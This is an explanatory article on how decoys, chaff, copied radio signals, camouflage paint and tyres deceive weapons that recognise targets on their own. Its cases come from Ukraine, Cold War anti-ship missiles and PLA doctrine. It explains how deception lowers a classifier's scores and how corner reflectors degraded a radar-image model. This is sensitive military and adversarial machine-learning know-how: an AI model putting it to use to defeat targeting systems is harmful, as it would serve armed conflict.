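# Deceiving weapons that recognise their own targets: decoys, spoofing and adversarial patterns

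## What must a weapon do when it recognises targets on its own?

Onboard target recognition is software on a weapon that determines, from the weapon's own sensor data, whether something in view is a target. Tomahawk cruise missiles have used a simple version for decades, comparing the ground below them with stored images, according to The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*. In the 2020s the technique became cheap enough for expendable drones, which can now pick out trucks or tanks with a small camera and a low-cost processor. Both armies in Russia's war against Ukraine have put such drones into service.

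Jamming is a large part of the reason for building weapons that recognise targets on their own. A drone's operator normally works through a link, the radio or cable connection that carries sensor data from the drone and commands back to it. Jammers block radio links along the front, so a drone that can finish its attack without one is much more useful. But it then has only its own sensors and software to tell a real target from a false one, and the opposing army controls much of what those sensors pick up. That army can set out decoys (objects or signals that imitate real targets), repaint its vehicles, transmit counterfeit navigation signals, or print patterns that make an image-recognition model give wrong answers.

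Weapons chose among signals without supervision long before machine learning. Heat-seeking missiles steer towards a hot source, and Israel's Harpy drone can home on radar emissions without human intervention after activation, though Bode and Watts (2023) noted in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether any army has used it that way. A seeker (the sensor and processing that guide a weapon to its target) that works from camera images has to sort objects by appearance instead, and each of the several steps involved can go wrong.

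### One flight, from launch to impact

A fixed-wing drone programmed to look for military trucks on a supply road far behind the front must first reach the road. Where jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable, many drones compare camera images of the ground with stored maps, though this method also has weaknesses. According to Ukrainian military intelligence findings reported in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the Russian V2U attack drone can do this with imagery stored on a 128-gigabyte drive.

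People influence this stage before launch. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explained in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that units divide a road into sections and intelligence staff rank the vehicles and cargoes they want hit. A drone that navigates itself does not necessarily choose its own target, though news reports about "autonomous drones" often miss this distinction. For example, Ukrainian cargo drones fly without GPS on routes that software calculates, but an operator takes manual control for the final minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

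Recognition begins when the drone is over the road. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), divides recognition into three steps. The software first detects objects by scanning the scene for anything of interest. It then classifies each object, working out what it most likely is, such as a vehicle, a person or a building. Finally, it tracks the object, updating its position as both the object and the drone move.

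How early recognition can start depends on how many pixels the object fills. CSIS put the usual recognition range in combat at about 1 km, and at up to 2 km in the best conditions. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot flies through a video feed, could not recognise targets at 500 m. The remarks appear in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington research group. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, as may the CSIS study's use of interviews with people who build, buy or command these systems.

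Classification produces a score, typically between 0 and 1, for each kind of object the model can recognise. The software counts an object as a target only if its score exceeds a threshold that someone set beforehand. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, demonstrated such scores to a reporter for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. They appeared as percentages over images of Russian vehicles, up to 90% for some near the camera and lower for those in the background. These percentages need not match how often the model is right. An object that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples used to train the model, can receive a high score for no good reason.

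Once an object clears the threshold, the software locks on, follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into the object. CSIS watched a demonstration of a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law in which one algorithm tracks the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. This last part of the flight, called the terminal phase, can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian drone that circles over an area before diving, lock onto an armoured vehicle and then veer at the last minute into a pile of debris. ISW listed the episode among reported glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode.

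An operator with a working link can watch all of this on video. The most important moment is between classification and lock-on, when the drone has an object in view but is not yet committed to a strike. A person's review of the proposed target at that point is called the operator check. The operator can still have some control afterwards. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, the pilot can nudge the aim during the dive while the connection holds, and Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions (drones like the Lancet) with an abort function.

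The effect of losing the link depends on whether the operator has already examined the target. According to CSIS, portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m around a valuable vehicle. If a drone locks on from a kilometre away, the operator has examined the target before the jamming starts, and loses only the chance to correct or abort the attack. Hills, buildings and the large jammers that cover whole stretches of front can break the link before any target comes into view. The operator then can't check the target or use information the drone's camera can't capture, such as an intelligence report, the view from a second drone, or the knowledge that a wreck stood in the same field the day before.

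Armies can also maintain the link to the operator. In 2024 and early 2025, both sides turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt, while their machine-vision projects struggled. Azov has fitted Starlink satellite terminals to drones with a range of 250 km.

### Who picks the target

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Ukraine has no formal definition, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned craft with some automatic function. This helps explain why news reports fail to distinguish between three different arrangements.

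In the simplest arrangement, a person picks the target and the software only follows it. A decoy has to fool the person. Once the target is picked, the remaining danger is that the tracker slips onto something else, as the Lancet's apparently did. In a second arrangement, the software searches for and proposes targets, and a person approves them. A decoy then has to fool both, but concealment is easier because the operator may never notice a truck that the software doesn't propose. In the last arrangement, the software both proposes and approves targets. This is an unsupervised weapon, meaning one that selects or confirms its target with no person able to intervene at that moment, and an adversary needs to deceive only the software.

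Most Ukrainian terminal-guidance modules use the first arrangement. With the VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds the target on video and switches on the lock. With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot flips a switch, and the software locks on to the target and takes over. Russia's Tyuvik light attack drone also homes on a target chosen by an operator, according to its developers. Interviewees told CSIS that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, and no published trial supports them.

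### The Hornet and the V2U

The American-made Hornet is harder to classify, and the question matters because Ukraine has used so many of them. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 in about three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. In all of 2024, Ukraine aimed to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all kinds, out of nearly two million drones built.

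In daily use, a person seems to make the decision. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) describes several days with a crew whose operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The software then locks on and flies the drone to impact. In this account, the operator might be picking the target. The German newspaper BILD, as relayed by United24 Media, described software that does more, highlighting and ranking objects by itself, while the operator approves some of these proposals over Starlink.

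The Azov officer told The War Zone that the software can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved, but that the unit's policy requires a person to make the decision. If that is right, the operator check on a Hornet is a unit rule, and a unit could drop it without modifying the drone.

It is hard to reconcile with the position of the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy. A source close to the company said in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) that it does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was speaking about a different product, the Bumblebee quadcopter, which offers an operator targets to choose from. The reference yearbook of the defence publisher Janes credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement". Units do modify their Hornets, but the changes the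 Azov officer described were to engines and communications. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system.

Russian accounts add little. In a July interview, Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, asserted that the Americans had left the Hornet's choice of target entirely to program code (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). By October he was calling the Hornet's "smart AI" a myth and describing preset navigation and recognition algorithms (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). Both statements can be true, since a preset algorithm can select a target. But Kuzyakin builds drones for the Russian side, and the Ukrainian crews have their own reasons to stress human control. Most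 likely, the Hornet can attack unsupervised, but its crews usually supervise it.

The evidence suggests that the V2U selects and strikes targets using software alone. CSIS (2026) judged it likely to be fully autonomous because Ukrainian technical analysis found that the drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need and carried enough computing power to run recognition software. The missing radio is good evidence that nobody approves the strike, but weaker evidence that the drone selects targets, because a drone with no link may be flying to fixed coordinates, as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 has long done. CSIS based its judgement about target selection on the onboard computer and on observed behaviour in combat. A year earlier, ISW had described a Russian swarm drone with similar equipment that reportedly picked its own targets and needed no authorisation to strike. Russian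 forces were launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six.

Some months after those first reports, Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen people and concluded the opposite, that weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike with no pilot do not exist yet. The dispute is partly over what "exist" means. One Ukrainian developer in the same article said both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely, while another said nobody had made it reliable at scale. The V2U may operate unsupervised but perform poorly.

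The evidence for claims of fully unsupervised strikes on people is weaker. At a press event, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 operation with ten quadcopters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the operation near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that, outside the war, a Swedish drone picked and bombed its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. In practice, people probably set the area and target types for an unsupervised weapon before launch and have no say over which particular object it strikes.

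### Missed targets and false attacks

An adversary can try to make the weapon commit either of two errors. In a missed target, the weapon fails to recognise a real target. In a false attack, it strikes something that is not a target. Russian crews who paint their trucks in stripes hope to cause missed targets, and anyone who sets out an inflatable tank hopes to cause a false attack.

Both errors happen without any deception. When Ukrainian forces tried AI-assisted drones at the front, the drones often missed things that sharp-eyed pilots could see, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press. The officer gave the example of Russian tanks in fields, although developers had trained the models on such footage.

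Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The War Zone pointed out that an army in a very high-stakes war might set it low to get as many attacks as possible, while one under pressure to spare civilians might set it high. Armies do not publish their settings, so the numbers below are invented to show the effect. Suppose a group of drones passes over 100 military trucks and 1,000 other objects, such as civilian lorries, farm machinery and wrecks.

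| Threshold | Trucks accepted as targets | Missed targets | Other objects accepted as targets | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 30 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 4 | 9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly eliminates false attacks, but the software then fails to recognise 60 trucks. At 0.5, it wrongly accepts one in ten of the other objects. Because those objects outnumber the trucks ten to one, more than half of the objects it accepts are not trucks.

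If the enemy repaints the trucks so that each one's score drops by 0.2, only those that used to score at least 0.9 still pass the 0.7 threshold, and the drones find 40 trucks instead of 75. The army using the drones can recover the other 35 by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but then 100 other objects pass instead of 30, and any decoy that scores between 0.5 and 0.7 also starts to work. Hiding real targets and planting false ones therefore reinforce each other, even if different units do them for different reasons.

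With a working link, a person can approve each strike. The software can then run at the low threshold and propose all 190 objects, because a wrong proposal takes a few seconds of the operator's attention, provided the operator recognises it as wrong. Without the link, the drone will attack every object that clears the threshold.

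## How do decoys and copied signatures fool a weapon's sensors?

A decoy doesn't have to resemble a target in every respect, only enough to pass the weapon's threshold for identifying one. The seeker measures what is in view, such as the brightness of each pixel or the strength of a radar echo, and the software has only those measurements to work with. If a wooden howitzer and a steel one produce the same measurements, no program can tell them apart, however well it is trained.

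The match can often be loose, because recognition software may use only part of what the sensor records. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a naval association, gives the example of a model that learns from photographs that warships have grey hulls while container ships have black, blue or green ones. Such a model might sort ships by colour alone, so a freighter painted grey could pass for a destroyer even though the camera also recorded the containers on its deck.

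Most decoys differ from real equipment in how they move, how their temperature changes over time, what tracks they leave and where they stand. A difference can expose a decoy only if the weapon's sensors measure it and its software uses it.

### Visible light

A seeker with a camera relies on outline, proportions, colour, texture and shadow. At a kilometre, which CSIS reported as the usual recognition range, a vehicle fills few pixels, so a decoy with the right size and outline may be enough to fool it. The decoy's seams and sagging fabric become visible as the drone closes in, but by then the software may just be tracking the object and no longer checking what it is.

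Better cameras make convincing decoys harder to build. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, warned that automated image recognition can pick up flaws in a decoy's texture, shadow and geometry. Poor placement can also expose a decoy. During the 1999 Kosovo War, the Serbian army put some of its decoys, which included inflatable bridges, in places without roads or other infrastructure. Anyone with a map could spot this. A drone's classifier may learn something from the pixels around an object, but the lack of a road beyond the image doesn't affect its score.

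A lack of movement can also expose a decoy. A real howitzer arrives behind a truck, leaves ruts in the ground and often moves after firing, while a decoy tends to sit still on undisturbed soil. A reconnaissance drone that watches the same field for hours can reveal this, but an attack drone that passes once has only a few seconds of video. Some makers add motion to their decoys. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest builds mock radars with spinning antennas, according to Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups*.

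### Heat

The simplest heat-seeking missiles steer towards the strongest infrared source in a field of view that is often only one or two degrees wide. An aircraft under attack releases flares, which burn at least as hot as its engine exhaust. If the seeker follows a flare, the aircraft soon leaves the field of view, and the missile rarely finds it again. Nobody guides such a missile after launch, so the flare has to deceive only the seeker.

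Later seekers can check more than brightness, and *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* lists several differences that help them reject flares. A flare reaches full brightness abruptly, sits above or below the aircraft, and slows down because nothing propels it. A seeker that compares two infrared bands can also distinguish a burning flare from cooler exhaust. Designers would have had little reason to add these checks if flares had not worked against older seekers, but this doesn't show how often flares worked.

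A ground vehicle's heat pattern is more complicated than a single hot point. The engine and exhaust warm up during a drive, a gun barrel warms up with firing, and each part cools at its own pace. Robitaille notes that decoys often fail to give off heat that is consistent or changeable enough to deceive advanced thermal sensors. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Armed Forces' equipment allegedly destroyed by Russians*, which retells CNN's reporting, describes Ukrainian makers balancing cheap plywood, which lacks the necessary heat signature, against enough metal to be convincing. A small heater can imitate a warm engine at one moment, which may be enough to fool a drone that flies past once.

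### Radar

Chaff is a cloud of metal strips or metal-coated fibres that gives a strong radar echo. Ships release it against missiles that home with their own radar. Many anti-ship missiles of the Cold War flew to the area where the launch crew expected a ship, switched on their radar and steered towards an echo, and nobody could correct the choice. These missiles are the best-documented forerunners of today's unsupervised weapons, although their seekers did far less to distinguish one object from another.

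*An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) collects the combat record of these missiles from 1967 onwards. In 1967 Egyptian boats fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat, whose surprised crew took no countermeasures, and three hit. India fired nine in its 1971 war with Pakistan, and eight hit ships or shore targets. On 6 October 1973, off the Syrian port of Latakia, Syrian boats fired eight at Israeli missile boats, which launched chaff that deceived all eight. Over the whole 1973 war, Egyptian and Syrian forces fired at least 47 Styx missiles, and none hit.

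Chaff was one of several reasons the missiles failed. The Israeli boats also jammed them and manoeuvred at high speed, and gunfire brought some down. The boats were also small, and the Styx was a poor weapon against small vessels. When Egypt fired four at a fishing boat in 1970, none hit it directly, though a near miss sank it. The first battle of Latakia is the clearest case of chaff working, because Schulte attributes all eight misses there to chaff alone.

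Schulte also sorted the targets of all types of anti-ship missile by whether they could defend themselves and whether they did:

| Target | Share of missiles that hit, whole record | Share that hit, post-1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Had no defences | 91% | 98% |
| Had defences but did not use them | 68% | 63% |
| Used its defences | 26% | 45% |

"Defences" here includes guns and missiles as well as deception, so the table does not measure chaff on its own. But Schulte found that decoys, jamming or similar measures defeated the entire salvo whenever an alert crew used them. In 1988, for example, an Iranian patrol boat fired a Harpoon missile at three American warships. All three launched chaff, and the missile passed down the side of the cruiser Wainwright. During the Falklands War of 1982, chaff from the frigate Ambuscade diverted two Exocet missiles, which then found and hit the supply ship Atlantic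 Conveyor. In both cases the chaff deceived only the missiles' seekers, whereas the American forces who apparently wasted Harpoons on Libyan "phantom targets" in 1986 had been deceived themselves.

Missile designers responded, and by 2019 firing chaff on the threatened side of a ship was no longer enough. Crews needed specific patterns of it, according to Overt Defense's *Behind a Tin Foil Shield* (2019). A chaff cloud drifts and spreads, while a ship gives a compact echo that moves under power. Knight's *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (2024) reports that the US Navy eventually replaced chaff on its major warships with Nulka, a decoy that transmits its own signal. Aircraft can launch a small jammer called BriteCloud, which stores the attacking radar's signal and transmits a false echo copied from it.

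Imaging radar gives recognition software much more information. Synthetic aperture radar, a common type, combines echoes from many points along the sensor's flight path into a picture. Smooth surfaces and right angles show up bright, so vehicles tend to stand out from fields and trees. To pass as a tank, a decoy needs bright spots in roughly the right arrangement. Makers can add some of these spots with corner reflectors, three-sided pieces of metal that send radar energy back towards its source. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Metinvest's staff make theirs out of old barrels from the Russian oil company Lukoil.

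In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested whether such reflectors could hide vehicles from a machine-learning model. They left decoys for later work. They trained the model to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, which came from a public collection of vehicle pictures set into larger landscapes. Then they simulated the echo of a reflector about 30 cm wide and added it to the images.

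They scored the model by mean average precision. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles it finds. Both depend on the threshold, so average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall for one vehicle type. The final score is the mean over all ten types, and a perfect model would score 100%. A detection counted as correct only if it marked the vehicle's position accurately and named the right type.

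| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector on the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The drop to 32% may include vehicles that the model found but assigned to the wrong type, as well as vehicles it missed, because both errors lower the score. Although the experiment did not test decoys, the result for random placement indicates that a bright spot alone was probably a poor imitation of a vehicle. If the model had often mistaken a lone reflector for a vehicle with high confidence, the false detections would have reduced its precision, but the score stayed at 57%.

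Retraining almost completely removed the effect, but under favourable conditions. The model learned from the same kind of reflector in the same central position, and everything was simulated. Zhang and colleagues expected that a large enough reflector could still blot out a scene. They also noted that reflectors on a vehicle draw attention to it and might prompt the other side to check it with a camera or a person.

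An army also has to discover the trick before it can retrain its weapons. Zhang and colleagues allowed days to weeks for developing a countermeasure and hours for distributing it as software, but they said the time needed to detect the problem varies widely and depends partly on luck. Detection could take a long time for weapons without a link, because if a drone sends back no pictures, its owners have to guess what it struck.

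### Radio emissions and underwater sound

A weapon like the Harpy, which homes on radar emissions, measures the frequency, timing and direction of incoming pulses. A decoy only has to match what the weapon measures, so a transmitter with the right pulses will work without a hull, wheels or a warm engine. But a lone transmitter usually lacks the context of a real air-defence unit, which moves and has several radars and radios that switch on and off in response to one another.

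Knight describes two American devices that copy radio signatures. The Electromagnetic Warfare Decoy Emitter imitates the signals of tactical radio equipment and had passed laboratory tests by 2024. MAGPIE, which the US Army tested in early 2024, records a unit's signals and rebroadcasts them, so that a small device can pass for a command post. Both seem to be aimed mainly at the enemy's signal collection, where analysts may take part. In principle, copied signals could also fool a missile that homes on transmitters, but Knight gives no case of one striking a false transmitter.

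A homing torpedo can find a ship by listening for its propellers and machinery or by sending out sound pulses and following the echoes. An acoustic decoy plays back noise or returns false echoes, but a small device has trouble imitating a ship's length and wake. In 2024 Chinese researchers published a framework for underwater drones that detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a surface vessel, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

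### The price of matching several sensors

A decoy needs more features for each additional type of sensor it has to fool. It needs the right shape and colour for a camera, a source of energy for a heat sensor, and metal for radar, which makes it heavier. These features also have to be consistent, with the warm patch where the engine appears to be and a radar echo the right size for the hull. When the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division worked with Georgia Tech students in 2023 on a decoy of the Bradley armoured vehicle, one team worked on appearance, one on heat and one on radio signals. The finished decoy had to be light enough for one infantry squad to carry.

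Robitaille puts the price of conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000 and describes versions that match many spectral bands as significantly more expensive. A multispectral sensor compares 3 to 15 bands of radiation, while a hyperspectral one records hundreds and can identify an object's material, so silk painted to look like steel would not fool it. But hyperspectral sensors are still experimental and too expensive for most drones, so decoy-makers can usually ignore them. For the same reason, armies consider combining sensors as a defence against decoys.

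A cheap decoy can deceive a cheap attack drone that has one small camera. ABC17 News' *True to life but without the price tag*, a CNN report from 2023, reports that Metinvest builds its copy of the American M777 howitzer mainly from old sewer pipe for under $1,000, while the real gun costs several million dollars.

### Wooden and inflatable vehicles in Ukraine

The first widely reported success came in 2022, when Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, the American rocket launcher. In a Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald, a senior Ukrainian official said the copies drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had found the copies and relayed their locations to ships in the Black Sea. As far as the account shows, the copies fooled people looking at drone video, rather than the missiles' own seekers.

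The official spoke anonymously and had an interest in the story, but Russia's own announcements lend it some support. An American diplomat said Russia had reported hitting more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon had supplied 16 and said all were accounted for. Exaggeration and hits on decoys could each explain part of the discrepancy.

Metinvest has made decoys on a larger scale, and Militarnyi reported that the company had handed over 250 copies of artillery pieces and radars. In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal, in an article adapted by Metinvest (2023), reported that Russian forces had destroyed about half of the company's decoys. Soldiers return the wreckage after a hit, so the company has some physical evidence of the losses. But the figure does not measure the share of attacks that the decoys diverted, because shelling aimed at something else can wreck a plywood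 gun, and a commander with plenty of ammunition may fire at an object without being sure it is real.

The company considers a decoy successful if it is destroyed, and its designers rework any model that survives too long, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The designers can judge whether a decoy is convincing by whether it is struck, without knowing how the Russians chose their targets. The same method would work against recognition software they had never seen.

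A decoy can cost far less than the weapon used against it. In Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*, the Ukrainian military spokesman Yurii Ihnat compared an Iskander ballistic missile, at up to $4 million, with decoys worth up to $25,000, a ratio of 160 to 1 at the maximum prices. An Iskander normally flies to a location that people chose before launch, so here too the decoy probably deceived a person. With a cheap attack drone the ratio is much smaller, and the attacker's main loss may be the missed chance to hit a real target.

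The Lancet, the Russian drone from the previous section, is a closer test because it carries a camera all the way to the target. Militarnyi reported that even Lancet operators could not recognise the copies as fakes. The report again describes people being deceived, and the lock-on mode of some Lancets would not correct an operator's mistake.

Russia uses decoys too. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) relays the Telegraph's November 2026 finding that Chinese-made inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were listed on online marketplaces, some of the aircraft for only a few hundred dollars. One manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that imitate heat and radio signatures as well as appearance, though the cheapest ones may not include those features. The total volume is unknown. Since the start of the full-scale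 invasion, Russia has imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under the customs code that the decoy-makers use, but the code also covers sports and camping equipment. The only firm figure is from 2021, when Russian media reported at least 48 million roubles of spending on inflatable decoys.

Russian troops also use decoys to draw attention away from real weapons nearby. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy launchers left in plain view close to well-hidden real ones to mislead Ukrainian drone operators. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. Whether a person or software picked out the fake jet is unknown.

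None of these cases clearly shows a decoy deceiving onboard target recognition with no person involved. This may well have happened, since Russia launches V2U drones into areas full of decoys. But a drone with no link to its operators sends back no video for them to publish, and the army that set out the decoy finds only wreckage, from which it cannot tell how the drone chose its target.

### China's "counter-AI warfare"

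China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has made this kind of deception part of a broader doctrine. Defense One describes how PLA writers treat an opponent's AI as a target, under the name "counter-AI warfare", and divide the attack into three parts. The first targets data. Troops change how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors, use coatings and emitters to imitate a different vehicle, down to its engine vibration, or insert corrupted examples into the opponent's data. The second uses specially designed inputs to exploit weaknesses in the algorithms. The third targets computing power, by destroying data centres and communication links or by flooding sensors with so much noise that the computers cannot keep up. The newspaper PLA Daily argued that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach.

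Only some of these methods would work on a weapon that has lost its communications link. The recognition model is stored on board, so destroying a distant data centre would not affect the weapon in flight. Corrupted training data could do great harm, but the attacker would have to plant it long before launch. Altered signatures require no access to the weapon or its software and take effect when the sensor records them.

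An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, shows how the PLA hopes to use decoys to make an enemy's artillery reveal its positions. The Red commander said the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", meaning imitated signatures of units and troops. The Blue force gave away its own positions by firing at them, and seemed to destroy Red's artillery in waves. When Blue's guns began moving to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

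According to Defense One, the ruse deceived Blue's sensors and its "AI-assisted targeting". That wording suggests officers were also involved in the decision, but the account does not separate their errors from the software's. It also relies on the winning commander's explanation, and armies like to publicise exercises that teach the intended lesson. The PLA's claim that decoys can increase the survivability of forces by up to 40% warrants similar caution, since Robitaille relays it without a supporting test.

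Commercial suppliers serve the same doctrine. JX Gauss, apparently part of the group that sells inflatables to Russian buyers, advertises full-size decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The PLA is also preparing its own personnel to face decoys. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has since urged the army to add deception to its simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the machine.

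## Why can paint or old tyres hide a vehicle from a classifier?

Unusual paint or a layer of tyres makes a real target look unlike the images that developers used to train the recognition model, whereas a decoy produces measurements that resemble a target's. The people applying the paint don't need access to the model if they can reasonably guess that its training images showed ordinary trucks or bare aircraft.

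### What a model learns from its training images

Developers train a classifier on labelled photographs, often thousands of them, rather than giving it a definition of a truck. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The model can come to rely on any visual feature that helps predict the label, even one that has little to do with being a truck. Russian military vehicles often share camouflage schemes and markings, so a model can come to rely on those as well, as Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

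*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this unintended reliance on convenient cues a shortcut. It gives the example of a medical model that made reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia. A shortcut, such as sorting ships by hull colour, does no harm as long as new images resemble the ones the model was trained on.

An example with invented numbers shows how paint can push a truck's score below the threshold. Suppose a simple classifier adds up the evidence from three features, subtracts a fixed amount, and converts the result, z, into a score between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z).

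| Contribution to the total | Plain green truck | Same truck with stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the cab and cargo bed | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Row of wheels | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Plain dark-green surface | +1.0 | 0 |
| Fixed amount | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total, z | 2.0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.88 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the software accepts the plain truck and rejects the striped one. The outline and wheels are still visible under the stripes, but each adds a little less to the score, and the surface adds nothing. Real networks combine far more features in more complicated ways, and their developers usually can't list the most important ones.

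An odd pattern lowers the classifier's score only if it weakens features that count towards that score. A different odd pattern could leave the score unchanged or even raise it, because this calculation doesn't measure how strange the object looks. An army that repaints its trucks has never seen the model, so it can't be sure how the paint will change the score.

People recognise objects in disrupted images better than neural networks do. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They showed 20 people photographs of everyday objects for a fifth of a second each and gave the same photographs to several networks. In one test they cut the photographs into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, such as edges and small parts. People kept 76% of the accuracy they had on intact photographs, while ResNet50,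 a widely used network, kept 28% with basic training. A ResNet50 with more modern training kept 62%, so training explains part of the gap.

Researchers still disagree about which features matter most. An influential earlier experiment had suggested that networks rely mainly on texture, the fine detail of a surface. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing away texture reduced the basic ResNet50's accuracy by only a fifth, although models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) then adjusted for how much each kind of disruption blurs the differences between categories, and found that networks of the same broad family were more sensitive to losing texture than to losing shape. Bold stripes disturb edges, texture and colour at once, so they could work whether networks rely more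 on shape or on texture.

Detectors of military vehicles have the same weakness. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle, then tested it on real photographs of some of the same types under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage, a covering designed to work against several kinds of sensor. The detector did substantially worse, even though most of the photographs were close-up shots from the ground in which the vehicle remained clearly visible. It had more trouble telling similar types apart than finding the vehicle. This camouflage would therefore hinder a drone that attacks any armoured vehicle less than it would hinder one looking for a particular howitzer.

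### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres across its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 km from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Tyres also appeared on other aircraft, including Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 strike jets.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia used the tyres to confuse seekers, though some observers took them for improvised armour. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets at the end of their flight, and had begun firing a version of its own Neptune missile with a similar seeker. Such a seeker compares the scene with a stored library of target images, so it may not contain a trained classifier. Tyres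 could still spoil the match by breaking up the edges of the wings. They could also alter the heat image, because rubber and metal warm and cool at different rates.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, mentioned the tyres in a public discussion of AI. She said that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this to confirm its theory. Moore was well placed to know about such models, and she called the tyres a "classic" example, which suggests that specialists were already aware of the problem. But she gave no test results, and her remark is better evidence of how the models behave than of what Russian commanders intended.

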